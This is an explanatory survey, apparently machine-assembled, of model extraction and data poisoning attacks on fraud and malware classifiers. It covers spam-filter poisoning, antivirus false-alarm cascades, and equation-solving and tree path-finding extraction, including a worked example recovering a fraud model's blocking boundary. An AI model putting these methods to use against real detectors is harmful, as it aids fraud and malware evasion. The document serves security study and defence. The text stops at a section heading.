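# Model extraction and data poisoning attacks on fraud and malware classifiers

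## How outsiders reach fraud and malware classifiers

Fraud detectors decide whether a card payment should go through, and malware classifiers decide whether a file is harmful. Both are machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. They are exposed to model extraction and data poisoning because outsiders supply their inputs and usually find out the answers. In model extraction, an outsider sends a classifier many inputs and uses the answers to build a working copy. In data poisoning, an outsider adds or alters some of the training examples so that the classifier learns something wrong.

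Security researchers have studied these attacks since the mid-2000s, when the targets were spam filters and worm detectors. How far an attacker gets depends considerably on ordinary product design: how much information the classifier returns, who logs the query, and what the company later does with the submitted file or payment.

### What goes in and what comes out

A malware classifier takes in a long list of measurements of a file, called features. Ember 2018, a public dataset of Windows programs, has 2,381 features for each program, including statistics of its byte values, its header fields and its readable strings. These features are static, meaning that software can compute them without running the program. In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) attacked both stand-alone models of this type and commercial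 antivirus products, which combine machine learning with several other detection techniques and report a single verdict.

Much of the data a fraud detector uses comes from outside the payment it is checking. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes raw features, such as the amount, the card brand and the merchant's country, from aggregated features, which the system computes from earlier transactions on the same card or at the same terminal. It represents a payment as a triplet, x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩. The fraudster controls x_c (the amount, for instance), knows but cannot change x_k (the card number), and does not know x_u, which is mostly the transaction history. The detector f returns 1 to block the payment and 0 to accept it. It accepts only if a set of human-written rules and a trained model both return 0.

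A fraud detector is awkward to copy because two payments that look identical to the fraudster can get different answers if their histories differ. The fraudster also can't tell from a refusal whether a rule or the model caused it. Someone probing an antivirus product has much the same trouble.

Fraud and malware classifiers typically produce a score, such as an estimated probability of fraud. A threshold then turns the score into a hard label, which gives only the class. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless files or honest payments that the classifier flags. Rigaki and Garcia used a threshold of 0.8336 for the public Ember model and 0.5 for two models from Sorel20m, another public malware dataset. They compared models at fixed false positive rates, usually 0.01 or lower, because a scanner can harm a computer by removing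 files it needs.

Shops make the same choice. According to *Fraud scores explained*, by the payment company Stripe, some businesses score aggressively to limit losses, while others hold back to avoid losing customers. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains how merchants can change the level at which Radar, its fraud detector, blocks payments. The same payment can therefore pass at one shop and fail at another. A copy of the classifier built from one shop's refusals would reproduce that shop's threshold.

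### Late labels and frequent retraining

Malware labels come from scanners and human analysts, and people who train models often get them second-hand. Part of the Ember data was unlabeled, so Rigaki and Garcia counted a file there as malicious if it had an antivirus class name and as benign if it did not. They also collected harmless files from VirusTotal, a public scanning site, by searching for the tag "trusted". These shortcuts are sensible, but they let one scanner's mistake enter models trained by people who never examined the file.

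Fraud labels come mainly from chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank returns the money. This usually happens weeks after the sale, and until then a successful fraud looks like a legitimate payment in the records. In the example in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a payment that Radar blocks never goes to the card network, so no later chargeback can show whether the block was right. Investigators can supply some of the missing labels, but they see only the few most suspicious payments, as Lunghi and colleagues point out.

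Models can be retrained much faster than fraud labels arrive. In March 2021, Stripe was advertising that its infrastructure let it retrain models every day. A team that retrains daily has to decide whether to include last week's payments before disputes arrive. Including them labels the newest successful frauds as legitimate, but leaving them out makes the model lag behind new kinds of fraud.

Attackers depend on retraining to get poisoned samples into a model, but retraining also makes any copy of the model outdated. Rigaki and Garcia assume that an attack on an antivirus product must be quick enough that the vendor's updates don't defeat it.

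### Extraction, evasion and poisoning

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker changes an input so that the model misclassifies it, but doesn't change the model itself. For example, a malware author might alter a file until a scanner passes it.

In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies samples in the model's training data. NIST classifies these attacks by aim. Availability poisoning degrades the model as a whole until its owner can no longer use it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to misclassify any input that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. To use a backdoor, the attacker must get the trigger into the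 training data and later present an input that contains it.

In many settings the attacker can supply samples but can't control their labels. Poisoning under this constraint is called clean-label poisoning, and NIST gives malware classification as an example. Anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, which labels it using antivirus signatures or another external method. A fraudster using a stolen card is in a similar position, because the label depends on whether the cardholder complains. A fraudster using their own card has more control over the label, since they choose whether to dispute the charge.

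NIST classes model extraction as a privacy attack in which someone with query access obtains information about a model's architecture or parameters. Attackers of security classifiers often need only a surrogate model, a copy trained on the target model's outputs, whose internals can differ from the original's. The query budget is the number of queries they can make to the target. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call the copy a substitute model and use "fidelity" for how closely it matches the target.

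Rigaki and Garcia describe two kinds of model thief, who need different copies. A thief who wants to resell the model needs an accurate copy, ideally one that outperforms the original. A malware author needs fidelity, meaning a copy that reproduces the target's decisions, including the errors that could let malware through. They can then test altered files privately on the copy and send only the promising ones to the real scanner. NIST likewise describes extraction as often a step towards another attack.

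### Five points of contact

A prediction API, or endpoint, is any interface outsiders can reach that takes an input and returns the model's answer, whether or not its owner meant it for the public. *ATLAS* (2020), the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, counts indirect access through a product or service as access to the model, so under that definition a checkout page is also an endpoint.

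The most private route is an antivirus product on the attacker's own machine. It returns a hard label; Rigaki and Garcia knew of no product that gives a confidence score. With the internet connection off, nobody else sees the queries and the files cannot enter anyone's training data, but the attacker may be testing only part of the product. In one case in the ATLAS catalogue, a commercial product extracted features on the user's computer and sent them to a classifier in the cloud. A vendor with that design can log every query and could keep the features for training. Rigaki and Garcia warn that heavy probing of a connected product is easy to detect. That design also puts the feature extractor on the attacker's computer, and the researchers in the ATLAS case reverse-engineered it to learn what the classifier measured.

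Public scanning sites return far more information per query. VirusTotal uses over 70 scanners and blocklisting services, according to its *How it works*, and a user sees each engine's label for the file and how many engines flagged it, such as 44 out of 60. But the attacker gives up secrecy, because VirusTotal can record the upload, shares the results with partner companies, which use them to improve their own systems, and may give the file itself to premium customers. Of the five routes, this one has the best-documented path from a stranger's submission to a vendor's training data. An attacker could use VirusTotal's *Private Scanning*, which keeps files from third parties, but that service leaves out the partners' antivirus verdicts that the attacker wants.

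VirusTotal controls who can submit known clean files more tightly than it controls ordinary uploads, which anyone can make. Software makers can upload their programs to a service called Monitor, and VirusTotal's *Antivirus Partners* describes how a vendor receives any of those files that its engine wrongly flags. A malware author could misuse a channel that vouches for files, and VirusTotal verifies developers before giving them an account.

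A paid scoring API gives the most detailed answers and has the most identifiable customers. When Radar blocks a payment, Stripe gives the merchant a risk level, a reason, a short message and, on certain plans, a numerical score. A score helps someone copying the model much more than a verdict does, because it shows whether a change to the input moved the payment towards or away from the threshold. However, the provider handles every request and can trace it to a business account. Stripe also offers Radar's signals for payments that other companies process, according to *Protect your business from fraud*, so more businesses can query it. Since Radar trains on data from many companies, one merchant's payments may influence the answers that others get.

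An outsider needs only a card, not a contract, to query a fraud model through a checkout page. The buyer learns only whether the payment went through, and a refusal may have nothing to do with the fraud model (the card may be short of funds). The merchant, the payment processor and the card's bank can each log the attempt. Lunghi and colleagues stress that each query is itself an attack, because it is a real payment on a real card, which the detector may then block. This limits the number of queries, though criminals who test stolen cards with small purchases already make such queries in bulk. Accepted payments can later become training examples, labelled according to whether a chargeback follows.

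The last route is metadata. In another ATLAS case, researchers found that an email security product left its model's scores in message headers, so they could collect scores by sending mail. The mail system handles each query like any other message, so a filter that learns from incoming mail could also learn from the queries.

### Taking the model file instead

All five routes require the attacker to query the model. An attacker who can download the model file doesn't need to, and NIST treats attacks on the platforms that host models as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. Monitoring an endpoint for suspicious queries won't detect a download.

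Alfredo Oliveira and David Fiser of the security company Trend Micro looked for such files in container registries, servers that store packaged software for other machines to download and run. In *Silent Sabotage*, they report 8,817 supposedly private registries that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Trend Micro says this is double the number it observed in 2023. About 70% of the registries (6,259) also appeared to accept uploads. The 3,579 registries that the pair analysed in depth contained 1,453 different AI models.

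They inferred write access from the servers' responses and uploaded nothing. An independent researcher tried uploading harmless packages to 4,569 open registries and succeeded with 3,719, so the inference looks sound. Write access is the more serious part of the finding because an intruder could replace a model with an altered version for the owner to deploy. NIST would call that model poisoning, because the attacker changes the model directly and needs no training samples. Almost half of the models were in ONNX, a common file format with no built-in check for whether a file has changed since its maker produced it.

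The case is evidence of carelessness on a large scale, but it does not show that anyone has stolen a fraud or malware classifier this way. The companies Oliveira and Fiser discuss sold smart-city surveillance, the two tampered only with their own mock-up, and MITRE lists the case (AML.CS0028) as an exercise.

### Agreement when fraud is rare

Someone who builds a copy from answers, with no file to compare, needs a way to tell how good it is. The usual measure is agreement, the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the target give the same answer, errors included. With f for the target, g for the surrogate and X for the set of test inputs, Rigaki and Garcia's definition is:

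Agreement(f, g) = (number of x in X for which f(x) = g(x)) / (number of inputs in X)

The agreement rate can be very misleading for fraud classifiers. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and that the target model catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,000 honest ones, which is 999 payments. It flags 1,799 payments in all and accepts the other 998,201. A "copy" that has learned nothing and accepts every payment agrees with the target on those 998,201 payments, or 99.8% of the total. It is also more accurate than the target, with 1,000 errors against 1,199.

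Malware studies partly avoid this problem through their choice of test data. The Ember test set holds 100,000 malicious files and 100,000 harmless ones, so a copy that passed every file would agree with a good detector only a little more than half the time. A model has to imitate the detector to reach 99% agreement on that set, whereas on a realistic stream of payments a model can reach 99% by accepting everything. For fraud detectors, a more useful measure is agreement on the payments that the target flags, where a copy that accepts everything scores zero. This measure has to be read together with the copy's own false positive rate, since a copy that blocked every payment would score 100%.

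## Poisoned spam filters and shared antivirus data, 2004 to 2020

Early research on attacking security classifiers was mostly about evasion. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and others tried padding spam with innocent words or replacing incriminating words with synonyms. By 2006 a few researchers had begun to study attacks on the training data. The 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes two of these attacks, both on systems that learned to recognise internet worms.

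Autograph watched the traffic of suspicious machines and wrote blocking rules from the patterns it found. Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok showed that an attacker could first behave suspiciously and then send traffic that resembled legitimate traffic, causing Autograph to write rules that blocked legitimate traffic. James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song proposed attacking a detector called Polygraph in a similar way, by adding irrelevant features to malicious examples. In both attacks, the examples were correctly labelled as malicious because they came from an attacker, but the innocent material they contained caused the harm. The same method works on spam filters, and it appeared again in a series of antivirus false alarms.

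### Teaching a spam filter to block good mail

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation trains one filter on everybody's mail and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly. In their scenario, the attacker can write anything in the body of a message but does not control the headers, and the victim always labels the attacker's mail as spam.

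SpamBayes gives each word w a score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in good mail:

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

Here s(w) is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and h(w) is the share of good messages that contain it. Scores range from 0 for a word seen only in good mail to 1 for a word seen only in spam. SpamBayes adjusts these scores for rare words and combines the most informative ones into a score for the whole message. By default, it accepts messages that score up to 0.15, marks those above 0.9 as spam, and marks the rest as "unsure".

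Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 good ones, and a word appears in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the good ones. The word's score is 0.09. If an attacker sends 100 spam messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.83. A common word that appears in 50 spam messages and 500 good ones also starts at 0.09, but the same 100 messages raise it only to 0.23. The attack therefore does the most damage to less common words, such as the names of people and products.

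The simplest version, the dictionary attack, puts an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words into each message. Nelson and colleagues built a more effective attack from the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and misspellings. When 101 such messages made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of good mail. A user who keeps losing good mail will probably turn the filter off, which lets all the spam through.

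The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the messages were very long. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the whole original training set. An administrator who checked message lengths would almost certainly have noticed it.

A focused attack needs less text but more knowledge of the target email. A contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer could send the customer spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and staff. The researchers simulated this with 20 target emails. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. In another test, the attacker guessed half the words, and adding 100 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000 made the filter misclassify the target 32% of the time.

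Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It trains a small filter with and without each new message, and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse. In a small trial, RONI caught every dictionary attack message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not identify focused attacks, which target an email that has not yet arrived. A second defence, which reset the filter's thresholds after each training run, kept good mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then marked almost all spam as unsure.

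On the SpamBayes mailing list that April, Justin Mason suggested that RONI might be worth building into the filter, and Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that training a filter by hand already involved something like it, "just intuitively". Nelson and colleagues had shown that an outsider could corrupt the learning method of a widely used filter with correctly labelled mail, but they tested this on an archive of old email. Recorded attempts by criminals to skew a live filter, Gmail's, came later.

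### Choosing the most damaging training point

Attacking SpamBayes takes little mathematics because the filter scores each word independently, and adding more words never weakens the attack. For most other classifiers, it is hard to predict the effect of one extra training example.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out how to choose that example. A support vector machine, or SVM, separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap between them as it can. The attacker wants to add the one point that makes the trained SVM as bad as possible:

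maximise over p: L(p) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k · f_p(v_k)), summed over k = 1, …, m

where f_p is the SVM obtained by training on D ∪ {(p, q)}

D is the existing training data, p is the point that the attacker adds, and q is its label, which the attacker fixes in advance. The examples v_1 to v_m are a separate set that the attacker uses to measure the damage, and y_k, either +1 or −1, is the true class of v_k. f_p(v_k) is the SVM's output for v_k. Its sign gives the predicted class, and its size reflects the distance from the boundary. Each term of the sum is zero if the output is far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and grows as the output moves in the wrong direction. L(p) is the total loss on v_1 to v_m.

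The problem has two levels because training is itself an optimisation. On the inner level, the owner's software finds the SVM that best fits D and the added point p. On the outer level, the attacker looks for the p that makes the trained SVM worst. Whenever the attacker moves p, the inner problem has a new solution.

Biggio and colleagues avoided retraining the SVM from scratch for every possible p, which would be slow. A small movement of p usually changes the trained SVM smoothly, so they could calculate which direction increases the loss fastest. Their method copies a real example, gives the copy the wrong label, moves it a small step in that direction, and updates the SVM. It repeats the last two steps until the loss barely increases. The method can stop at one point even when another would increase the loss more.

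They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, training SVMs to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. In the runs they showed, adding one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training sets held only 100 images, and results varied a lot between runs. Still, each attack started from an image with a flipped label and raised the error rate considerably more than the flipped label alone.

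The attack would be harder to carry out against a real malware classifier. It assumes knowledge of the training data, which the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists as a limitation. Biggio and colleagues themselves called this assumption generally unrealistic, and suggested that an attacker could use a substitute dataset drawn from the same source. They were more worried about letting the attacker choose the label q, because a spammer cannot make the recipient label a message as good mail. Clean-label backdoors, which researchers later planted in malware classifiers, avoid this problem. The attacker must also turn the calculated p into a working program, but few sets of file measurements correspond to a program that runs, whereas any set of pixel values is an image.

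### Merging malware families

Security companies also use clustering, which groups files by similarity. Analysts use the groups to recognise variants of known malware, spot new families and write signatures. Clustering doesn't need labels, so an attacker only has to get files into the collection.

Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by its behavior in a monitored environment. They set it to use single-linkage clustering, which measures the distance between two groups by their closest pair of members. An attacker can easily merge two nearby groups by adding a sample between them. After each addition, the attacker looks for the next such sample that would do the most damage.

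The bridges had to be plausible malware, since a collector might discard a file that did nothing harmful. The researchers therefore started from real malware and added recorded behaviour without removing any. They made these changes to the feature lists that Malheur extracts, and noted that the difficulty of producing such behaviour artificially could vary with the monitored environment.

Each experiment attacked a random half of a collection of 3,131 samples gathered up to 2009. Before poisoning, Malheur found 40 clusters. Adding 2% of poisoned samples reduced these to 5, and adding 5% merged everything into one. Randomly altered malware had almost no effect because Malheur put each such sample in its own cluster.

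The attack worked less well on 657 samples from five malware families that were prominent in 2013. The bridges often fell too far from the groups they were meant to join, and the attack stalled before merging them all. The researchers thought this might be because the newer data had slightly fewer features to manipulate, 78 compared with 85. In both experiments the attacker knew all the data and the tool's exact settings, so the result with 5% is a worst case. The researchers also switched off Malheur's usual shortcut of comparing files with a small set of representatives. With the shortcut on, they would have needed a different attack.

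### Ten harmless files

Biggio and colleagues gave VirusTotal as an example of how a stranger's files could reach such a collection. By then, antivirus companies had learned that their shared data could spread mistakes. They exchanged malware samples and verdicts through threat feeds, which they used to update their own products, and some trusted their competitors' verdicts too much.

In 2009, a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners there flagged it, according to Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing*. Kaspersky then repeated the experiment and presented it to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten, and kept uploading all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, other companies were also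 flagging the ten files, with as many as 14 companies flagging a single file.

Kaspersky said it wanted to expose cheap product tests. Some testers used huge collections of unchecked files and decided which were malicious partly by counting how many scanners flagged them. An antivirus company could therefore lose marks for correctly passing a clean file that other scanners had flagged, and copying a rival's verdict was an easy way to protect its score.

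The rival company ESET, whose own product had flagged none of the files, was unimpressed by the experiment. ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the ten files. One had merely called them suspicious, and only in its online scanner. ESET also argued that a company might adopt a wrong verdict for a while and drop it once an analyst had looked at the file. Kaspersky conceded that aggressive detection rules probably explained some of the results, but rules alone seem unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives*, written with an ESET researcher, described false alarms passing from vendor to vendor as a major issue. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* called it an industry-wide problem that also affected Kaspersky.

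The fake verdicts came from a trusted company and others copied them, so this result did not require corrupting a learned model. ESET passed on a report that at least two products later flagged a trivial "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings as Kaspersky's files. If those products had adopted a rule against anything built that way, which ESET raised only as a question, the false verdicts had also led them to misjudge files that nobody had labelled.

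Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran its own test sometime before September 2012. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, described it to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and told it they were harmless. Seven products flagged them straight away, and a week later half of the products did. Unlike Kaspersky, Dr.Web had never flagged the files itself, so it had planted no verdict for others to copy. The first seven alarms were presumably those products' own mistakes, and the later ones most likely came from copying. Sharov is the only source for this account, and he was complaining about competitors that he thought followed others instead of doing their own analysis.

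### Doctored printer code and other false alarms

By 2012 someone was using shared antivirus data to cause false alarms. That November, Kaspersky's products began flagging legitimate software, namely the Steam games client, the Mail.ru game centre and the Chinese messaging program QQ. The company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), later explained in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that someone had added malicious code to copies of these programs. Over several months, the company had received several dozen such copies through VirusTotal and other exchanges. Its systems judged them malicious and stored them in a database. When the real makers released updates, Kaspersky's products flagged the new files too because they closely resembled the stored copies.

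Microsoft had the same trouble in March 2013, when many customers called to complain that its antivirus program had quarantined printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who ran its antimalware research, told Reuters that he needed about six hours to find the reason. Someone had added malicious code to a legitimate printer file. Microsoft had correctly classified the altered file as malicious, but the genuine file resembled it so closely that the program quarantined that too. Over the next few months, his team found hundreds and eventually thousands of legitimate files that someone had altered to look malicious.

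Other companies told Reuters of similar attacks. Avast's staff found many doctored network drivers, in versions for different languages. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, formerly AVG's chief technology officer, said waves of bad samples arrived about four times a year for some four years, until the beginning of 2013. They stopped after AVG added filters for them and improved its detection engine.

Unlike the test with ten harmless files, these attacks did not depend on copying. The altered files contained malicious code, so a company could analyse one carefully, label it correctly and still end up blocking the original. This resembles the focused attack on SpamBayes, in which a genuine spam message contains the words of an email that the attacker wants blocked.

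Whether the attackers corrupted a learned model depends on how broadly one defines "learned model". Neither Kaspersky nor Microsoft said a trained classifier had made the mistake. Their accounts fit a system that compares each new file with stored malware, much as Malheur assigns a new file to the nearest known cluster. Every stored sample in such a system can change later decisions, so adding doctored samples has much the same effect as poisoning training data. Two former Kaspersky employees said many smaller companies followed Microsoft's verdicts, so copying may then have spread the damage.

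### The allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015, the same two people anonymously told Reuters that Kaspersky had secretly tried for more than ten years to make its rivals' products flag harmless files, most intensively between 2009 and 2013. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They said Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his software. According to them, company researchers spent weeks or months at a time working out how rival products detected malware, then added bad code to common programs and uploaded the results anonymously to VirusTotal.

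Kaspersky (2015) denied all the accusations, calling them "meritless and simply false", and said that its only experiment had been the public one in 2010, with harmless files. The company also cited the Steam, Mail.ru and QQ alarms as evidence that it had been a victim. After those incidents, it said, antivirus companies met privately at a conference in Berlin in October 2013 to share information and agree on a response. Eugene Kaspersky recalled that the participants considered two suspects, another antivirus company or a capable malware author who was adjusting samples to avoid detection, but did not settle on either.

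The evidence for the allegations is thin. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case. The peak years the former employees gave match AVG's four years of bad samples, but those dates would fit any culprit. SecurityWeek reported that Liam O'Murchu of Symantec, another antivirus company, said Symantec had investigated the attacks without finding out who was behind them and had not suspected Kaspersky. John Hawes of the testing organisation Virus Bulletin doubted that a company would take such a risk for a marginal benefit. But Kaspersky's own false alarms in 2012 don't clear it, since a victim could also have attacked others. The doctored files were real, according to several competing companies, but nobody has publicly established who made them.

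Antivirus companies meanwhile became less trusting of one another's detections. Hawes told SecurityWeek that his organisation used to see false alarms spread quickly from product to product because automated systems relied too heavily on other companies' detections, but that it had seen considerably less of this in the previous year or two. In 2015 VirusTotal began asking large software makers for details of their programs, so that it could tag their files when sending them to antivirus companies, as a warning that other scanners' alarms might be mistaken. This doesn't help small developers whose files VirusTotal doesn't know.

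### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

The best-known claim that someone poisoned a malware classifier through VirusTotal is MITRE's case AML.CS0002, which MITRE dates to 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. They investigated and found that many samples had arrived on a popular sharing platform within a short time.

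All the samples had the same compile time, equivalent text strings, and code that was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had taken one piece of ransomware and used a publicly available tool to generate mutated versions of its code. Most of these versions would not run, but several antivirus companies still began to classify them as members of the ransomware family.

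MITRE's entry goes further and states that the mutated samples poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to identify the family. This is an inference from the uploads and the verdicts. The entry doesn't name a model trained on the samples, compare any model's performance before and after, or give an example of a harmless file wrongly flagged or working ransomware missed as a result. It also doesn't state the uploader's motive. Someone testing which mutations would get past the scanners might have uploaded much the same files.

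The label was defensible, since a broken copy of a ransomware program is still derived from that program. Scanners that recognised the copies may have been working as intended. To prove poisoning, McAfee or another antivirus company would have had to show that training on the copies made a classifier worse at judging other files.

Later listings don't supply the missing information. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the description and credits McAfee. An early version of MITRE's own entry, in a copy of its files hosted by Hack Liberty, credits Christiaan Beek of McAfee with reporting the case but gives the source as "None". The current entry lists no references either.

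## Recovering a model from its answers, 2005 to 2020

Alongside work on what an attacker could feed a spam filter, researchers studied what an attacker could learn by querying one. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer has perfect knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic. Their spammer has only a test account behind the filter and sends messages to that account to see which ones arrive.

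### The cheapest message that gets through

This spammer's ideal message is the one that sells best, and every change makes it less effective. They also have one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. They need a message that passes and is nearly as effective as any passing message can be, but they don't need a copy of the filter. Lowd and Meek wanted to know how many queries it takes to find such a message.

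They concentrated on linear filters, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features can vary smoothly, the attacker starts with one message that was blocked and one that passed, and changes the first to match the second one feature at a time until the filter's answer flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker adjusts that feature until the message only just passes, then moves each of the others in turn until the answer flips again. A feature that flips the answer after a small move has a large weight. Each of these line searches takes few queries, because every query halves the interval that contains the flip. The attacker can then get past the filter at the lowest cost by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

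Words are harder to handle because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a fast general method. But the spammer doesn't need to know this. They can start from a message that passes and keep undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. If every change costs the same, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

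To test this, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and let a simulated attacker use 23,000 English words. More than half the time, the attacker found a message within 17% of the minimum cost. The median attack took 261,000 queries on one filter and 119,000 on the other, and the longest took almost 6.5 million. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut the medians to 25,000 and 10,000. In 16% of runs on the first filter and 28% on the second, the attack could not start because no change to the words in the message body altered the filter's answer.

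Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer with some knowledge of the subject could succeed with far fewer queries. They left open what happens when the attacker doesn't know the features, when the owner often retrains the filter, or when test queries are too expensive to send. All three conditions are normal in attacks on fraud detectors.

### Solving for the weights

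By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML were selling machine learning as a cloud service, and their prediction APIs returned precise scores along with the predicted class. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can sometimes use these scores to copy a model with school algebra.

Their simplest target was logistic regression, which calculates a probability p from features x_1 to x_d:

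p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_1·x_1 + … + w_d·x_d + b))

The weights w_1 to w_d and the intercept b are secret. Converting the probability into log-odds removes the curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_1·x_1 + … + w_d·x_d + b

Each query therefore gives one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough, as long as no equation follows from the others.

Take an invented fraud model with two features. The first, x1, is how far the payment exceeds the shop's average, in hundreds of dollars. The second, x2, is the distance between the buyer and the billing address, in thousands of kilometres. A thief sends three payments and reads the scores, first at full precision and then rounded to two decimals:

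| Payment (x1, x2) | Score | Log-odds | Rounded score | Log-odds from rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.0474 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1192 | −2.00 | 0.12 | −1.99 |
| (0, 1) | 0.2689 | −1.00 | 0.27 | −0.99 |

The first payment gives the intercept, −3. Raising x1 by one adds 1 to the log-odds, so its weight is 1, and raising x2 by one adds 2, so its weight is 2. A score of 0.5 means log-odds of zero, so if the shop blocks payments that score above 0.5, the boundary is the line x1 + 2·x2 = 3. The thief now knows that an average-sized payment passes up to 1,500 km from the billing address, and that one made at the billing address passes at up to $300 above average.

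Rounding the scores barely protects the shop's model. An attacker working from the rounded scores recovers weights of about 0.95 and 1.95 and an intercept of −2.94. For an average payment, this puts the boundary at about 1.51 instead of 1.50, a difference of 10 km. For a buyer at home, it puts the boundary at about $309 instead of $300.

The same method works on real models, which have more features. Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regression models trained on a range of public datasets, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The cost depends only on the number of features, so copying a model trained on a billion payments costs no more than copying one trained on a thousand.

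Neural networks also return probabilities, but their equations are not linear, so the attacker has to search numerically for weights that fit the answers. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy with 99.96% agreement on test data. Knowing the type of model also helps the attacker. The researchers copied one logistic model almost perfectly with 530 queries, but when they assumed it was a neural network, ten times as many queries gave only 99.5% agreement.

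The attack on Amazon's service needed an extra step because Amazon transformed inputs before they reached the model. It sorted each numerical feature into bins and gave every bin its own weight. The researchers found the edges of the bins by changing one feature at a time and watching for jumps in the score. They could then apply the same transformation and solve the equations. Copying a model trained on census data this way took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes, and cost $0.15. The researchers tested real services but attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

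### Following the branches of a tree

Equation solving doesn't work on decision trees. A tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether the amount is over $40, until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same score, so a small change to the input usually leaves the score unchanged.

In a decision tree, a score with many decimals can identify the leaf that produced it. Tramèr and colleagues used this in a method they called path finding. The attacker sends a random input, notes the score, and varies one feature across its range, for example from 0 to 100, while holding the others fixed. If the score changes, the tree must test that feature, and the attacker finds the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. Doing this for every feature gives all the conditions for reaching the first leaf. Each new score found along the way belongs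 to another leaf, which the attacker explores in the same way until every leaf found has been explored.

BigML made this easier by accepting incomplete inputs. When an input lacked the feature needed for the next test, the service stopped and returned the score for that point in the tree. The attacker could therefore start with a blank input and fill in one feature at a time. Only the feature in the tree's first test changed the answer, and the attacker could work down the tree from there.

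On BigML's live service, the researchers exactly copied a 26-leaf tree that rated loan applicants. Path finding took 1,722 queries with complete inputs and 1,150 with incomplete ones. A public spam-detection tree, which they queried on their own machine, was harder to copy. It had 219 leaves but only 78 distinct identifiers, so the attack could miss a test that separated two leaves with the same identifier. With complete inputs, 42,324 queries gave 87.2% agreement on test data. Incomplete inputs raised agreement to 99.7% with about half the queries.

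### Copying from labels alone

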